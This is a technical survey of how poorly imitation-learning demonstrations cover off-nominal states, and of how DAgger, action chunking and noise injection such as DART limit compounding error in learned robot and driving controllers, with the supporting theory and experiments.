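# Coverage of off-nominal states in imitation learning data and the robustness of learned controllers

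## What off-nominal states are and why demonstrations rarely contain them

Imitation learning builds a controller, the program that turns a machine's observations into actions, by copying an expert that can already do the job. The expert is usually a person with a steering wheel or a joystick, but it can also be a planning program with information that the finished controller will lack, such as an exact map. A demonstration is a recording of one run, with the sensor readings and the expert's actions at each moment. Researchers have used imitation learning to steer cars, fly drones and move robot arms, often because showing the right behaviour is easier than writing it down.

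Behaviour cloning is the plainest form. Given K recorded pairs of a state s and the expert's action a, training looks for the settings θ of the controller π that make

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. Some versions measure the gap between the two actions differently, but all of them are ordinary supervised learning, the same sort of problem as training a spam filter.

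We can judge a learned controller by its prediction error or by a closed-loop test. Prediction error measures how far the controller's actions fall from the expert's on demonstrations held out of training. In a closed-loop test, the controller runs the machine, so its own actions determine what it observes next. The two can disagree badly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained many driving networks in a simulated city and found that two with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. This is partly because averaging the errors hides their pattern. Small steering errors that alternate between left and right make the car weave slightly, but errors of the same size that are always to the left take it off the road.

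A controller can have low prediction error and still fail on a real robot. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of controller to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, then ran them 930 times on a low-cost arm. The version with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. The ranking by error is not quite fair, because Cowling scored the four kinds over different numbers of future steps, but this does not affect the success count. In 96% of that version's runs, the arm never left its rest pose. Held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this failure, because the human demonstrator always moved.

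### The car that has only driven in the middle of the lane

A nominal state is one the expert visits when the task goes as intended. An off-nominal state is any other state. The machine reaches one through its own error, through a disturbance such as a gust or a shove, or by starting somewhere unusual.

The standard illustration comes from one of the first learned drivers, ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van around 1990. Suppose every recorded drive stays in the centre of the lane. The training images then all show the road from the centre, paired with the steering that keeps the car there. When the network drives, it will sooner or later stray a little, say half a metre to the right. No training image shows the road from that position, and the data contain no example of steering back to the centre. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for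 Autonomous Navigation* identified this as a flaw in simply training on a person's driving.

The problem has persisted beyond the small networks of that period. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes a case in which a behaviour-cloned driver starts near the road edge, steers too little and drifts off the drivable surface. The same network trained by self-play (practice in simulation among other learned drivers) slows down and returns to its lane. Such states are common in self-play and rare in expert driving logs, but the two training methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing states.

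A state is off-nominal when the demonstrations don't cover it, whether or not it is dangerous. A car half a metre from the centre line is safe, but it is off-nominal if nobody recorded a drive there. The boundary depends on the expert's habits, and a more careful expert makes the nominal region narrower. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a small drone that learned to fly through forest from a human pilot. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. An imperfect controller ended up heading directly for a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been, and the data contained no examples of the hard turn it then needed.

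Recording more demonstrations of the same kind does not fix this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to steer a kart in a video game whose track floats in space, so any large error ends in a fall. Adding more laps by the human expert did not improve the controller, because most laps were nearly identical. In Super Mario Bros., the character kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated what to do when right next to one.

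### How small errors add up

Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the controller meets in use. In most supervised learning, the model's predictions don't affect its later inputs, so the shift comes from changes in the world after the data was collected. In imitation learning, the controller's own actions also cause shift. A driving controller that steers slightly wrong, for example, changes every later image it receives.

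This leads to compounding error. The car steers a fraction too little and ends up a few centimetres to the right. The view is now slightly less like the training images, so the next action is probably slightly worse, and the car moves further right. The expert also makes small errors, but notices and corrects them before they grow. In the worst case, the controller's expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the run.

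That is a worst case, and it requires the controller to err. A controller that copied the expert perfectly would visit only the expert's states. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested how much this matters on 100 random grid worlds, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal square and avoid penalty squares. With a simple linear model, adding labelled states from the robot's own runs clearly beat plain demonstrations. With deep decision trees, which can represent the expert's behaviour, the advantage almost disappeared. But the setting may favour plain demonstrations. The robot slipped to an unintended neighbouring square 16% of the time, whether the expert or the learned controller was in control, so the expert's own runs already contained slips and recoveries, far more than a driver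 on a dry, straight road provides.

### Three things called coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data includes the states and scenes the controller will encounter, paired with useful actions. Papers use the word for at least three different situations, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

Off-nominal states are sometimes states close to the demonstrated path. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a setting where the right action is known at each recorded state s, but the robot in use encounters s + Δ, where Δ is a shift away from s. A car twenty centimetres off centre, for example, needs roughly the recorded action plus a modest correction.

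States that follow a real mistake are different because they may require an action that never occurs in a clean run. Laskey and colleagues also had people train a real robot to push one block clear of its neighbours. In the demonstrations, the arm moved forward and from side to side. After a half-trained controller made errors, the arm sometimes had to back up or change direction sharply, which the demonstrators had rarely needed to do. *PGDG* (2026), a method for generating training data for two-armed robots, draws on earlier arguments that standard demonstrations contain too few failures and corrections.

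Coverage can also refer to scenes or layouts that differ from those recorded. This mismatch can exist in the first camera frame, before the controller has made any mistake. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) reports that simulated controllers succeeded at high rates in their training scenes, but their success rates dropped sharply when the appearance, lighting or distracting objects changed, even though the right action stayed the same. Moving the target object is harder in one respect, because the right action changes too. Cowling measured coverage of target positions by locating the green ball in every recording. The ball in a typical held-out recording was 19 mm from the nearest ball position in the training data with 12 demonstrations, and 5 mm with 200.

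Covering off-nominal states and covering new environments require different remedies. Jolting the expert's hand during recording adds states near the demonstrated path, but it doesn't add new kitchens. Recording in fifty kitchens does, but if the expert makes no mistakes, the data may still contain no examples of a dropped cup.

### A state without a useful action does not help

All three kinds of coverage depend on the action recorded with each state, as Pomerleau's fix for the lane problem shows. For each camera image, software produced 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van seemed to be elsewhere on the road. Pomerleau also changed the steering label on every copy to the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. The original labels would have trained the network to carry straight on when the van was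 beside the verge. After the correction, about five minutes of human driving were enough to train the network to steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes the same remedy on a later car, using extra views shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, on the grounds that data from the human driver alone is "not sufficient".

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) injects noise into the expert's control signal during some of the recording, which pushes the car off course. The training data includes the driver's corrections but not the noise. If the noise were included as an action to copy, the data would contain demonstrations of veering off the road.

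In the case of Cowling's motionless arm, the data contained the relevant state but paired it with the wrong action. The recordings began with a short idle stretch before the demonstrator moved, which paired the rest pose with "hold still". With that stretch cut out, matched controllers succeeded in 34 of 70 runs, compared with 2 of 40 before. Removing these states helped because the actions paired with them were unhelpful. This was one task on one arm, and lighting dimmer than in the recordings probably contributed to the failure to start.

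### DAgger: labelling the states the controller actually reaches

If the trouble is that nobody knows in advance where the controller will stray, an obvious response is to let it stray and then ask the expert what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and training on those demonstrations produces a first controller.
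2. That controller runs the task, errors included, while a recorder stores the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the next controller trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the best controller on a validation check becomes the final one.

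The expert can also act for a share of the time in step 2, with that share shrinking each round. Early controllers are poor and spend a lot of time in states that a better one would never reach. In the Mario game, a little of this mixing raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages around 4,200 long, probably because the data otherwise filled up with Mario stuck in the same spot.

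In the kart game, each round of DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled moments. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The improvement came from which states were labelled and not just from the amount of data, since extra expert laps had not helped the plain approach.

DAgger is hard to use with a human expert because the person must label states without being in control. In the forest experiment, the controller flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on its flight. Without feedback, the pilot tended to turn too far, and the controller could learn the exaggerated turns. The pilot also reacted late to unexpected turns. To reduce these errors, Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen showing roughly where each command would have taken the drone, and let the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of its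 real speed.

In the block-pushing study, ten students each trained the robot both ways, with 60 demonstrations or labelled runs apiece. Plain demonstrations gave about 60% success and DAgger about 40%. When Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to label their own earlier driving of the robot, the labels matched what they had done only loosely (the correlation was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement). Poor labels probably don't explain the whole difference, because the states that DAgger collected also called for more complicated actions, and the controllers trained on them predicted held-out labels less accurately. The pilot study was too small to show how much each cause contributed. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, suspected that sharing control by switching between driver and controller also makes the steering feel delayed and degrades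 the labels, so they had the driver take over for whole stretches instead.

DAgger's other drawback is that the learner must be allowed to err. For the drone, this meant flying at trees. The pilot could take over or force a landing before a crash, but the data then lacked some of the states DAgger would have collected. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) adds that much of the labelling effort goes to states that neither the expert nor a good controller would ever visit. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017) also points to computing time, since DAgger works poorly unless the controller is retrained often. In a simulator, a program can act as the expert and supply the labels, and crashes do no damage, so simulator results can make DAgger look more practical than it is on a real machine.

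### Kinds of evidence

Whether off-nominal data is worth its cost depends on the task, the expert and the kind of coverage in question. Researchers have approached this with several kinds of evidence, which answer different questions:

- Proofs establish how fast errors can grow under stated assumptions, and which data is enough to prevent it. Whether a given robot meets the assumptions is a separate matter.
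- Simulator experiments can change one ingredient of the data and repeat the test many times, so they are good at showing cause. Their physics and their experts are often cleaner than real ones.
- Computed flight solutions come from spacecraft and drone problems in which a solver can work out a correct action from almost any starting state. They show how widely the data needs to spread when labels are accurate and plentiful.
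- Real-robot trials show whether a gain survives friction, delay and human labelling. The number of runs is usually small.
- Dataset studies vary what a collection holds, such as the number of rooms or the share of failed attempts, and ask which differences matter and whether anyone could have measured them before training.
- Stress tests change the conditions after training is over. They locate the point at which a controller breaks, but unless the researchers also varied the training data they cannot say whether better coverage would have saved it.

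## Mathematical results on error growth and on the data that prevents it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the worst case mentioned in the previous section, in which mistakes grow with the square of the length of the run. Take a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Suppose the learned controller π picks a different action from the expert π\* in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

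$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T arises because the controller has T chances to make its first mistake, so the probability of making one is up to Tε. The other arises because the mistake may put the controller in a state that no demonstration contains, where in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, up to T of them. If a controller errs once in a thousand steps, T²ε for a thousand-step run is 1,000, which is the cost of failing at every step, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

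Errors do grow this fast in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. It errs on 1% of predictions when given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous output instead, one error makes the following predictions wrong until another error happens to correct them, and Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

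### When the expert can recover cheaply

The T² arises because ε describes the expert's states while the controller runs on its own. DAgger removes this mismatch by having the expert label states that the learner reached. For a controller that errs at rate ε on the states it visits itself, Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof imagines a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more chance to err, which adds at most u times the probability of an error at that step. After T such moves the learner is acting alone, and the total added cost is at most uTε.

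If the expert can recover within a few steps, as a driver half a metre off centre can, u is a small constant. With u = 5, the bound on the extra cost in the thousand-step example falls from 1,000 to 5. If one wrong action can send the vehicle off a cliff, u is about as large as T, and labelling the learner's states does not improve the worst case.

DAgger is guaranteed to produce at least one controller that satisfies this bound, plus a constant, if it runs for enough rounds. The required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. This is pessimistic for the kart game, where 15 rounds were enough for laps of about 1,000 steps. But the bound can be weaker than it looks, because ε is the error of the best single controller on all the states collected. This can be much larger than the error on clean demonstrations if the learner's states require more complicated actions, as they did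 in the block-pushing study. The theorem also assumes that the expert's labels are correct.

### Plain demonstrations can be enough when actions are discrete

These two bounds suggest that behaviour cloning is inherently worse than methods that query the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap comes from the analysis and the choice of loss. They studied behaviour cloning with the log loss, which trains a controller to give high probability to the expert's recorded actions:

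$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{extra cost of a run} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

R is the range of possible total costs for a run, and |Π| is the number of controllers that training chooses among, which measures how flexible the model is. T does not appear in the formula. If the only cost is failing at the end, R is 1 and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T, so the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T².

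The proof counts runs that contain a disagreement, whereas the older one counted individual steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert take the same actions and so visit the same states. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. A learner that would rarely depart from the expert during a demonstration will also rarely do so when acting alone, and a departure reduces the total reward by at most R. With the log loss, the probability of any disagreement in a run falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is. Ross and Bagnell's inequality still holds, but the new proof shows that fewer demonstrations are enough to make Tε small.

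The result needs the set of possible controllers to include one that acts exactly as the expert does. It also depends on whether the expert is deterministic and whether the controller uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical controllers do. When every step can cost up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the extra cost of a run below a fixed level grows as follows:

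| Expert | Controller's parameters | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Same at every step | In proportion to T |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | In proportion to T² |
| Random, worst case | Same at every step | In proportion to T² |
| Random, mistakes cheap to recover from | Same at every step | In proportion to T |

Foster and colleagues also proved that for deterministic experts and shared parameters, querying the expert during training cannot improve on the first row in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. This fits the grid-world experiment described earlier, where DAgger's advantage almost disappeared once the model could represent the expert. It also suggests that DAgger can still do better in practice partly because real controllers often cannot reproduce the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the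 practical considerations that their comparison may miss.

Within these conditions, off-nominal data is unnecessary.

### Small errors at every step

A steering angle or a motor speed is a real number, and a learned controller almost never outputs exactly the expert's value. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise with the problem of learning an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope at most 1, from n exact samples. The typical error can shrink to about 1/n, but in the worst case the probability of predicting a new value exactly is zero, however large n is. If every difference counts as a mistake, ε stays at 1 in that case, and the bounds above give no useful guarantee.

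The useful question for a robot is then whether small differences stay small. Control theory has a property for this called incremental stability. Take two copies of a system, start them in states x₁ and x₁′, and give them actions u₁, u₂, … and u₁′, u₂′, … . The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, at every time t,

$$\lVert x_t - x_t' \rVert \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1 - x_1'\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k - u_k'\rVert$$

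The first term means that a difference in starting state fades by a factor ρ each step, and the second means that the effect of a difference in actions fades in the same way. If the two copies start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than d, their states never differ by more than Cd/(1 − ρ), however long they run.

A system can be stable in this sense with or without feedback. Many robot arms are stable without further feedback because a built-in controller drives the arm to whatever position it receives as a command, so two arms given the same commands end up in the same place wherever they started. A broomstick balanced on a hand is stable only while an expert balances it, so the definition applies to the stick and the expert together, and the u's stand for disturbances added to the expert's actions.

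An expert who always recovers makes the system stable while the expert is in control. In use, the learner has replaced the expert, so that stability is no longer guaranteed.

### A one-dimensional example

Consider a system with a single number x as its state:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t)$$

Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 10% per step. The expert applies u = −0.6x, which turns the equation into x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so deviations halve each step. Under the expert's control, the system is incrementally stable, with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

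Suppose that every demonstration starts at x = 0. The expert has nothing to correct, so the data consists entirely of the state 0 paired with the action 0. A learner fitting u = kx gets zero prediction error with any value of k, however many of these demonstrations it is given. Values between −2.1 and −0.1 would stabilise the system, but the data gives no reason to prefer them. If the learner picks k = 0, a disturbance of 0.01 grows by a factor of 1.1 each step and reaches about 1.17 after 50 steps.

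If we add random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each executed action and record the action that the expert intended, the noise pushes the state away from zero while the expert pulls it back, so the states spread out with a standard deviation of about 0.115. Every recorded pair lies on the line u = −0.6x, and ordinary regression recovers k = −0.6 exactly. The learner now halves an error each step, and a disturbance of 0.01 falls below 0.00001 in ten steps.

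If the recording had stored the noisy executed action, the regression would have to average out the noise, and its estimate of k from 50 steps would typically be off by about 0.12. That estimate would be accurate enough to stabilise this system, but storing the noisy action would reduce accuracy for no benefit.

### Two settings where errors grow exponentially

The example depends on demonstrations that contain no variation, but Simchowitz and colleagues proved that error can also grow exponentially with smooth experts and varied demonstrations. They gave two lower bounds, each showing that error must grow this way for some family of problems. Neither implies that a typical robot behaves so badly. In both, the learner receives only clean demonstrations and is not given the system's equations.

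The first bound concerns systems with smooth, deterministic dynamics and a smooth, deterministic expert, which are incrementally stable both without feedback and with the expert. It applies to learned controllers that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple, meaning that the average action varies smoothly with the state, the controller uses only the current state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Most plain behaviour-cloned networks are roughly of this kind. On these problems, the prediction error on the expert's states shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the closed-loop error over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times that rate, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

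The argument rests on a pair of systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, and the demonstrations vary only the second. The learner can copy the expert's reaction to the second coordinate but never sees its reaction to the first. Write a for the learner's own reaction to the first coordinate. With one choice of numbers from the construction, an error in that coordinate is multiplied each step by

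$$1.5 + a \quad\text{in one system, and}\quad -0.875 + a \quad\text{in the other.}$$

Stabilising the first system requires a to be near −1.5, while the second requires it to be near 0.875. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the error grow by about 19% a step in both. Applying no control would keep either system stable, but a learner that did this would fail to copy the expert on the coordinate that varies in the demonstrations. In the full construction, the initial error comes from a separate region where the expert follows a curved rule that a finite number of demonstrations cannot fully determine.

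The learner's difficulty is missing information, so a better training algorithm does not remove it. The bound covers behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from the same fixed recordings, provided the resulting controller is simple. Simchowitz and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloned network on a simulated version of the hard system. During training, its closed-loop error rose while its prediction error on held-out data fell.

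The second bound applies to any learning method and doesn't restrict the controller, which may be random, jump abruptly between actions or remember its whole history. The system is still stable under the expert's control, but may be unstable without feedback. On these problems, the error grows at least in proportion to 2^T, again up to a cap.

The published theorem requires a state with at least 8 ln(2T) dimensions, which is 37 for a 50-step task. In one dimension, a controller with memory can avoid the error growth. For example, if the only unknown is whether the system flips the sign of x at each step, the controller can compare the first two states, work out the sign and cancel the growth from then on. The one-dimensional example above therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not an instance of the theorem.

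### Coverage as a density ratio

Theorists already had a way to measure whether data covers what a controller needs. Let d_π(s, a) be how often a controller π visits state s and takes action a there, and let μ(s, a) be how often that pair occurs in the data. The density ratio compares them at the worst point:

$$\sup_{s,a}\ \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If the ratio is at most 10, each state appears in the data at least a tenth as often as π visits it, and the average error on π's states is at most ten times the average error on the data. A small ratio therefore seems to indicate good coverage.

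Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that clean demonstrations are already the best possible data by this standard. When π is the expert, the data and the target have the same distribution, so the ratio is 1 everywhere, but the exponential lower bounds still hold.

The ratio does not prevent error growth because it describes the expert's states, and errors grow once the learner leaves them. Computing it for the learner's states instead helps little. In the one-dimensional example, clean demonstrations contain only x = 0, so the ratio is infinite whether the learner is at x = 0.01 or x = 1. The ratio does not measure distance from the demonstrated states, so it cannot distinguish a slight drift from a complete failure.

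Another problem is that the densities don't exist for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, which puts all its probability on a single action in each state. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning theory is to make the expert's policy noisy and learn from the noisy actions. This restores the densities but corrupts the labels, which leads to the same error as in the regression example above.

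Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a different condition is enough to limit error growth. The condition is that at every step after the first, the expert's states have a smooth probability density that spreads in all directions. If the expert and the learner are also deterministic and smooth, the system is incrementally stable under the expert, and the prediction error is already small, then the closed-loop error of plain behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to T, apart from a term for states near the edge of the spread. This holds even if the system is unstable without feedback. Intuitively, a smooth learner that predicts accurately throughout a region, and not just along a line, must also react roughly correctly to small deviations. But clean demonstrations are usually too narrow to meet this condition.

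### Executing several actions before looking again

Zhang and colleagues analysed two common practices that avoid exponential error growth without going back to the expert. The first, action chunking, leaves the demonstrations unchanged. The controller predicts a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, and executes it before predicting again.

Their theorem applies when the system is incrementally stable without feedback. If the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's run, summed over all steps, is at most a constant times the squared prediction error on the demonstrations, and this constant does not depend on T. The required length grows only with the logarithm of quantities such as C and how sharply the controller reacts, divided by ln(1/ρ), so systems that settle slowly need longer chunks.

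A learned controller can make a stable system unstable by reacting to a deviation in the wrong direction at every step. Chunks work because the controller does not react to the current state during a chunk, so the system's natural stability has time to shrink the deviation.

The one-dimensional example shows the effect if we replace 1.1 by 0.9, so that the system is stable on its own. Demonstrations that stay at zero still permit any gain. Suppose the learner picks the unhelpful rule u = 0.2x. Acting on every new observation, it multiplies an error by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 each step. Now suppose that it plans a chunk of ℓ actions at once, using a mistaken internal model in which the state shrinks to 0.7 of its value without control, and so to 0.9 with it. Over one chunk the real error changes by the factor

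$$0.9^{\,\ell-1}\,(0.9 + 0.2\,\ell)$$

A chunk of 10 steps multiplies the error by 1.12, compared with 2.59 when the controller reacts separately at each of the ten steps. A chunk of 20 steps multiplies it by 0.66, so the error shrinks toward zero over repeated chunks even though both the gain and the model are wrong.

A controller that predicts 20 actions but carries out only the first before predicting again still reacts at every step, so the first lower bound applies to it. The theorem also assumes that each learned controller is stable on its own internal model of the system. This assumption holds in the example, but ordinary training does not enforce it, and Zhang and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation.

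Action chunks do not help when the system is unstable without feedback. In the original example, with its growth factor of 1.1, demonstrations at zero are consistent with an all-zero chunk, and the error still grows by 10% a step.

### Adding noise while the expert acts

For systems that need feedback, the second lower bound rules out every method that relies on clean demonstrations alone, so the data has to change. Zhang and colleagues proved that noise injection is enough under certain conditions. The expert performs some runs undisturbed. In the others, each executed action includes a random disturbance of size up to σ, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended. Ordinary behaviour cloning then trains the controller on the combined data.

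The system must be incrementally stable with the expert in control. The dynamics, the expert and the learned controller must all be smooth, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. With half the runs clean and half noisy, the theorem bounds the squared deviation from the expert's run, added up over T steps:

$$\text{closed-loop error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{prediction error on the mixed data}$$

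The symbol ≲ omits constants that depend on the system. Growth in T is now linear instead of exponential. Data collection also happens only once and, unlike DAgger, doesn't require running the learner before training is complete.

This works because noise and learner errors enter the system by the same route. Close to the demonstrated path, a small deviation δ develops approximately as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (A_t + B_tK_t)\,\delta_t + B_t w_t$$

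A and B describe how the next state responds to small changes in the current state and action, K is the expert's reaction to a small change in state, and w is a disturbance to the action. Injected noise and a learner's mistakes are both kinds of w, so the noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where mistakes would push it furthest, and the data includes the expert's corrections there. The data does not have to spread in every direction, because small mistakes barely reach the directions that the noise barely reaches. This requirement is much weaker than the smooth density in the previous result.

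Clean runs are worth keeping because training on noisy runs alone can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error for noisy-only data that contains an extra term proportional to σ², the variance of the noise. They also constructed cases where an error of order σ⁴ is unavoidable. The leftover error may lie anywhere between these, but it grows with the noise in either case.

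The leftover error comes from a lack of data on the undisturbed path. When the action has many dimensions, a noisy run rarely passes very close to that path. Two experts that act differently only in a narrow region around it can then produce indistinguishable noisy data, although a single clean run would be enough to tell them apart. If their rules have limited curvature, they can differ by at most order σ² over a distance σ, which gives a squared error of order σ⁴. The one-dimensional example has no leftover error because its expert's rule is linear, so the rule away from zero also determines the rule at zero.

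Without clean runs, the upper bound is E/σ² + σ², leaving out constants, where E is the prediction error. Raising σ therefore shrinks the first term but increases the second. If E is one in a million, the best choice is σ² = 0.001, and the bound is 0.002. Mixing in clean runs removes the second term, so σ can stay large as the learner improves. With σ² = 0.01, the same E then gives a bound of 0.0001, a twentieth of the earlier value. Zhang and colleagues' refined analysis also indicates that once there are enough noisy runs, adding more makes little difference. In their simulator experiments, this single round of collection performed about as well as DAgger.

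### What the assumptions exclude

An engineer can't get a noise level or a chunk length for a particular robot from these theorems, because the limits depend on constants that are hard to measure on real hardware, such as C, ρ and the curvature of the expert's rule.

In the continuous-action theorems, the controller receives the full state as a list of numbers. A robot's camera may produce the same image in two different states, for example when the gripper hides the object it is holding. A slight movement can also change the image abruptly by creating a reflection or uncovering an edge. The network's output may then change sharply in response to a small change in state, which would violate the smoothness conditions.

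Contact between objects causes a similar problem in the dynamics. A finger one millimetre short of a cup exerts no force on it, but moving the finger two millimetres forward pushes the cup away. The approximate equation for δ fails at contact because a small disturbance no longer has a proportionally small effect. Zhang and colleagues expect their noise result to extend to piecewise smooth systems but have not proved it. They also caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

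The proofs assume experts who are more reliable than people. In the noise theorem, the expert reacts to each disturbance immediately, always gives the same action in the same state and always brings the system back. A person with a joystick reacts late and varies from run to run. Random variation alone can raise the number of demonstrations needed from T to T² in Foster and colleagues' worst case. Systematic errors, such as turning too far, fall outside the analysis because the learner would copy them. If the expert has information that the controller lacks, the condition that some available controller can match the expert also does not hold.

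All the bounds compare the learner with the expert in the same system, starting from the same distribution of states, so they do not cover changed scenes or objects.

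## Experiments that disturb the expert or its recorded path

The noise-injection theorem does not specify how much noise a particular robot needs. Eight years earlier, Laskey and colleagues had proposed a method called DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which estimates the amount from the learner's errors. If the noise pushes the expert off course about as far as the finished controller's mistakes would, and in the same directions, the demonstrations should contain the states the controller will later reach, along with the expert's corrections.

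### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

Let L be the total disagreement between the controller's actions and the expert's over a run of T steps, where each step contributes between 0 and 1. Write p_R for the distribution of runs when the controller acts, and p_Σ for the distribution when the expert acts with random noise of covariance Σ. Then

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\Sigma}[L]-\mathbb{E}_{p_R}[L]\,\bigr| \;\le\; T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D(p_R\,\Vert\,p_\Sigma)}$$

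The left side is the gap between the controller's error on the training data and its error in use. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when the noisy expert would often do what the controller does. Without noise, a deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so D is infinite as soon as the controller chooses a different one. The bound then places no limit on this gap for plain behaviour cloning, but this does not show that plain cloning does badly.

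To make D small, we would need to know the finished controller's errors before collecting the data that produces it. DART gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. The expert records some demonstrations, and training on them produces a provisional controller.
2. At each state in a held-out set of demonstrations, a program computes the difference e between the provisional controller's action and the expert's. The average of eeᵀ is a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors are in each part of the action and which errors occur together.
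3. The program rescales this matrix to match a guess at the finished controller's total error.
4. The expert records more demonstrations while noise with that covariance disturbs the executed actions. Training then uses all the demonstrations so far, labelled with the actions the expert intended.

For example, if the provisional controller's steering is typically off by 0.2 and its speed command by 0.05, the noise will mostly disturb the steering. Tripling the covariance would multiply the typical disturbances by √3, to about 0.35 for steering and 0.09 for speed.

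Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking tasks, with a program as the expert. The hardest task, Humanoid, has a 376-dimensional state and a 17-dimensional action. DART performed about as well as DAgger on all four tasks, while behaviour cloning fell short on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained the controller after every demonstration. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during collection by only 5%, whereas the controllers that DAgger ran to collect its states earned over 80% less reward than the expert. On a real walking robot, that drop would mean many falls.

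Laskey and colleagues also tested DART on a Toyota robot that had to push groceries aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people with robotics experience each recorded 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions. The controllers trained without noise cleared a path to the bottle in 49% of test runs. Success rose to 79% with triple the noise covariance, and was 72% with six times the covariance. The researchers suspected that the strongest noise was too much for the people to handle. Each controller had only 20 test runs, and the researchers chose the multipliers by intuition.

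### Does the shape of the noise matter?

In the walking tasks, the baseline with fixed, untuned noise probably did badly because its noise was 6 to 34 times too strong, not because the noise had the wrong shape. Laskey and colleagues took the result as a sign that the noise needs optimising, but the baseline gave every motor command a variance of 1, for a total variance of 3 on Hopper, 6 on Walker and Half-Cheetah, and 17 on Humanoid. In an appendix, they replaced DART's fitted covariance with random ones and varied only the total. Random noise with a total of 0.5 matched DART, and much larger or smaller totals could do far worse. The cupboard experiment had no fixed-noise condition, so it shows that adding noise helped but not that fitting the noise helped.

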